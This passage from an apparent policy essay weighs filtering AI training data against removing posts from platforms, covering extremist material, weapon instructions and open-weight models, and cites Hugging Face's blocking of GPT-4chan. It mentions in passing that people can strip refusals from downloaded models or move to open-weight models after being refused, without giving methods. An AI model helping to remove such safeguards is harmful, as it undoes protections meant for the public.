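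Filtering training data raises a weaker free-expression objection than removing posts from a platform, because the original page stays online. But mistakes are hard to reverse. A developer may have to retrain the model to recover what it would have learned, whereas a platform can restore a post in minutes. For extremist ideas, keeping the documents and adding context, an option Nikolaev and Mattheis leave open, seems better than deleting them all. The case for deletion is much stronger for weapon instructions, which few legitimate users need.

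Filtering has another advantage for open-weight models, because removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never had. Most other controls stop working once someone has downloaded the model. A site that distributes models can block new downloads, but anyone who already has a copy can keep using it. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from 4chan's far-right message board, because it could find no way to limit the model to research, according to Gahntz. People whom ChatGPT refuses or bans can also turn to an open-weight model, though nobody knows how many do.
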